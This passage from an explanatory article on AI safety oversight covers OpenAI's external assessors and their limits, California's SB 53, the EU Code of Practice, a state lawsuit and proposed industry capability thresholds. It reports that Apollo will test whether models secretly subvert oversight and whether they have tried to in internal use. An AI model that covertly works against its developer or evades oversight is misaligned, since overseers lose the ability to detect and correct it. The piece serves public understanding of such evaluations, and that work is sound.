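| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on publishing what staff tell them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
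| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and nothing public about internal models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to testing a safety case. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that models do not do so in demanding tests, that they have not tried to in internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Each claim could turn out to be false, and Apollo can run its own tests on unreleased models. It must also list the questions it couldn't assess, which is information seldom found in a completed form.

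The rules on publication are more worrying. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not on the grounds that a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned by talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know whether the missing information mattered.

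NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that in his last week there he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

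Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This gap matters because outsiders who study the model can find a danger that staff missed, but they can't discover that staff found one and the company carried on. Power criticised audits in which people checked the paperwork and ignored the danger. Here the assessors will examine the danger, but nobody independent will look at how the company makes its decisions, except perhaps Transluce. Transluce and OpenAI plan to arrange a second assessment in early 2027, with information on how test results affect releases.

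Timing could also make the findings less useful. At the pace OpenAI had planned for GPT-6.1 Astra, several newer models could appear before a four-month assessment ended. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. Security researchers give companies this time because publishing a flaw can help attackers. But if the model is already in use, the public may be exposed to a danger for months before learning of it.

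Anthropic's arrangement with METR promises broader access but is nearly as new. A result that changes a release would show that either programme is more than a line on a form. If assessors report a serious problem and the launch goes ahead on the same date with the same safeguards, the arrangement will only have satisfied item 5 on the six-item release checklist, that the team has consulted an outside reviewer.

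### What the law requires

Regulators can demand more than assessors who depend on an invitation can. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk that explains how they set thresholds, test for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards and use outside evaluators. When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must also report serious incidents and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. If it breaks its framework or makes materially false statements about the risk, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

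SB 53 mainly requires a document and a procedure. A developer must describe how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or let an official reject the developer's decision. A developer can now face a penalty for ignoring a promise that is still in its framework. It may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes any significant change within 30 days and gives its reasons.

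This answers part of the critics' complaint, since a rule still binds its author until the author rewrites it. It also gives a careful lawyer a reason to promise as little as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document to meet their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company analyses risk for legal purposes, using evidence such as model tests, outside research and monitoring after release. The state will probably find the more ambitious promises harder to enforce if they stay out of the legal document.

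The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more argument from developers. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must define in advance what risk it would accept, and go ahead only if it finds a model's risk acceptable. It must then send regulators a report that justifies this conclusion in detail, including the safety margin, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

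That last requirement combines the two approaches well, because staff have to argue for their verdict and say in advance what would defeat it. For instance, a developer might argue that a model is safe because it can't plan laboratory work, and record that the argument fails if a later version can. The threshold comes from the argument, so anyone who wants to move it has to explain what was wrong with the reasoning. A company could still write conditions so extreme that nothing would meet them, and a regulator would need enough expertise to notice.

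The Code also asks developers to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been assessed or the developer can't find anyone suitable. Anthropic carried over its verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 from an earlier model, which shows that much could depend on how developers interpret "similarly".

Courts can also review a developer's judgement, though usually after harm has occurred. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, which he has yet to prove. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, which OpenAI's assessors are not allowed to read.

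None of these laws solves the problem that competitors might not stop, which Karnofsky and Anthropic gave as their reason for dropping the promise to pause. On December 1, according to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed the next limit, though OpenAI left open who would enforce this. The proposal is an industry-wide if-then commitment, the only version that could reduce the risk in the five-developer example from 9.6 percent to near zero.

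The rule also needs a trigger that different companies can measure in the same way. OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The calculation is mechanical, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss improvements that come from reasoning in steps. OpenAI also calculated its published figures on internal code that outsiders can't check, so for now competitors would have to trust OpenAI to report whether it had crossed the limit.
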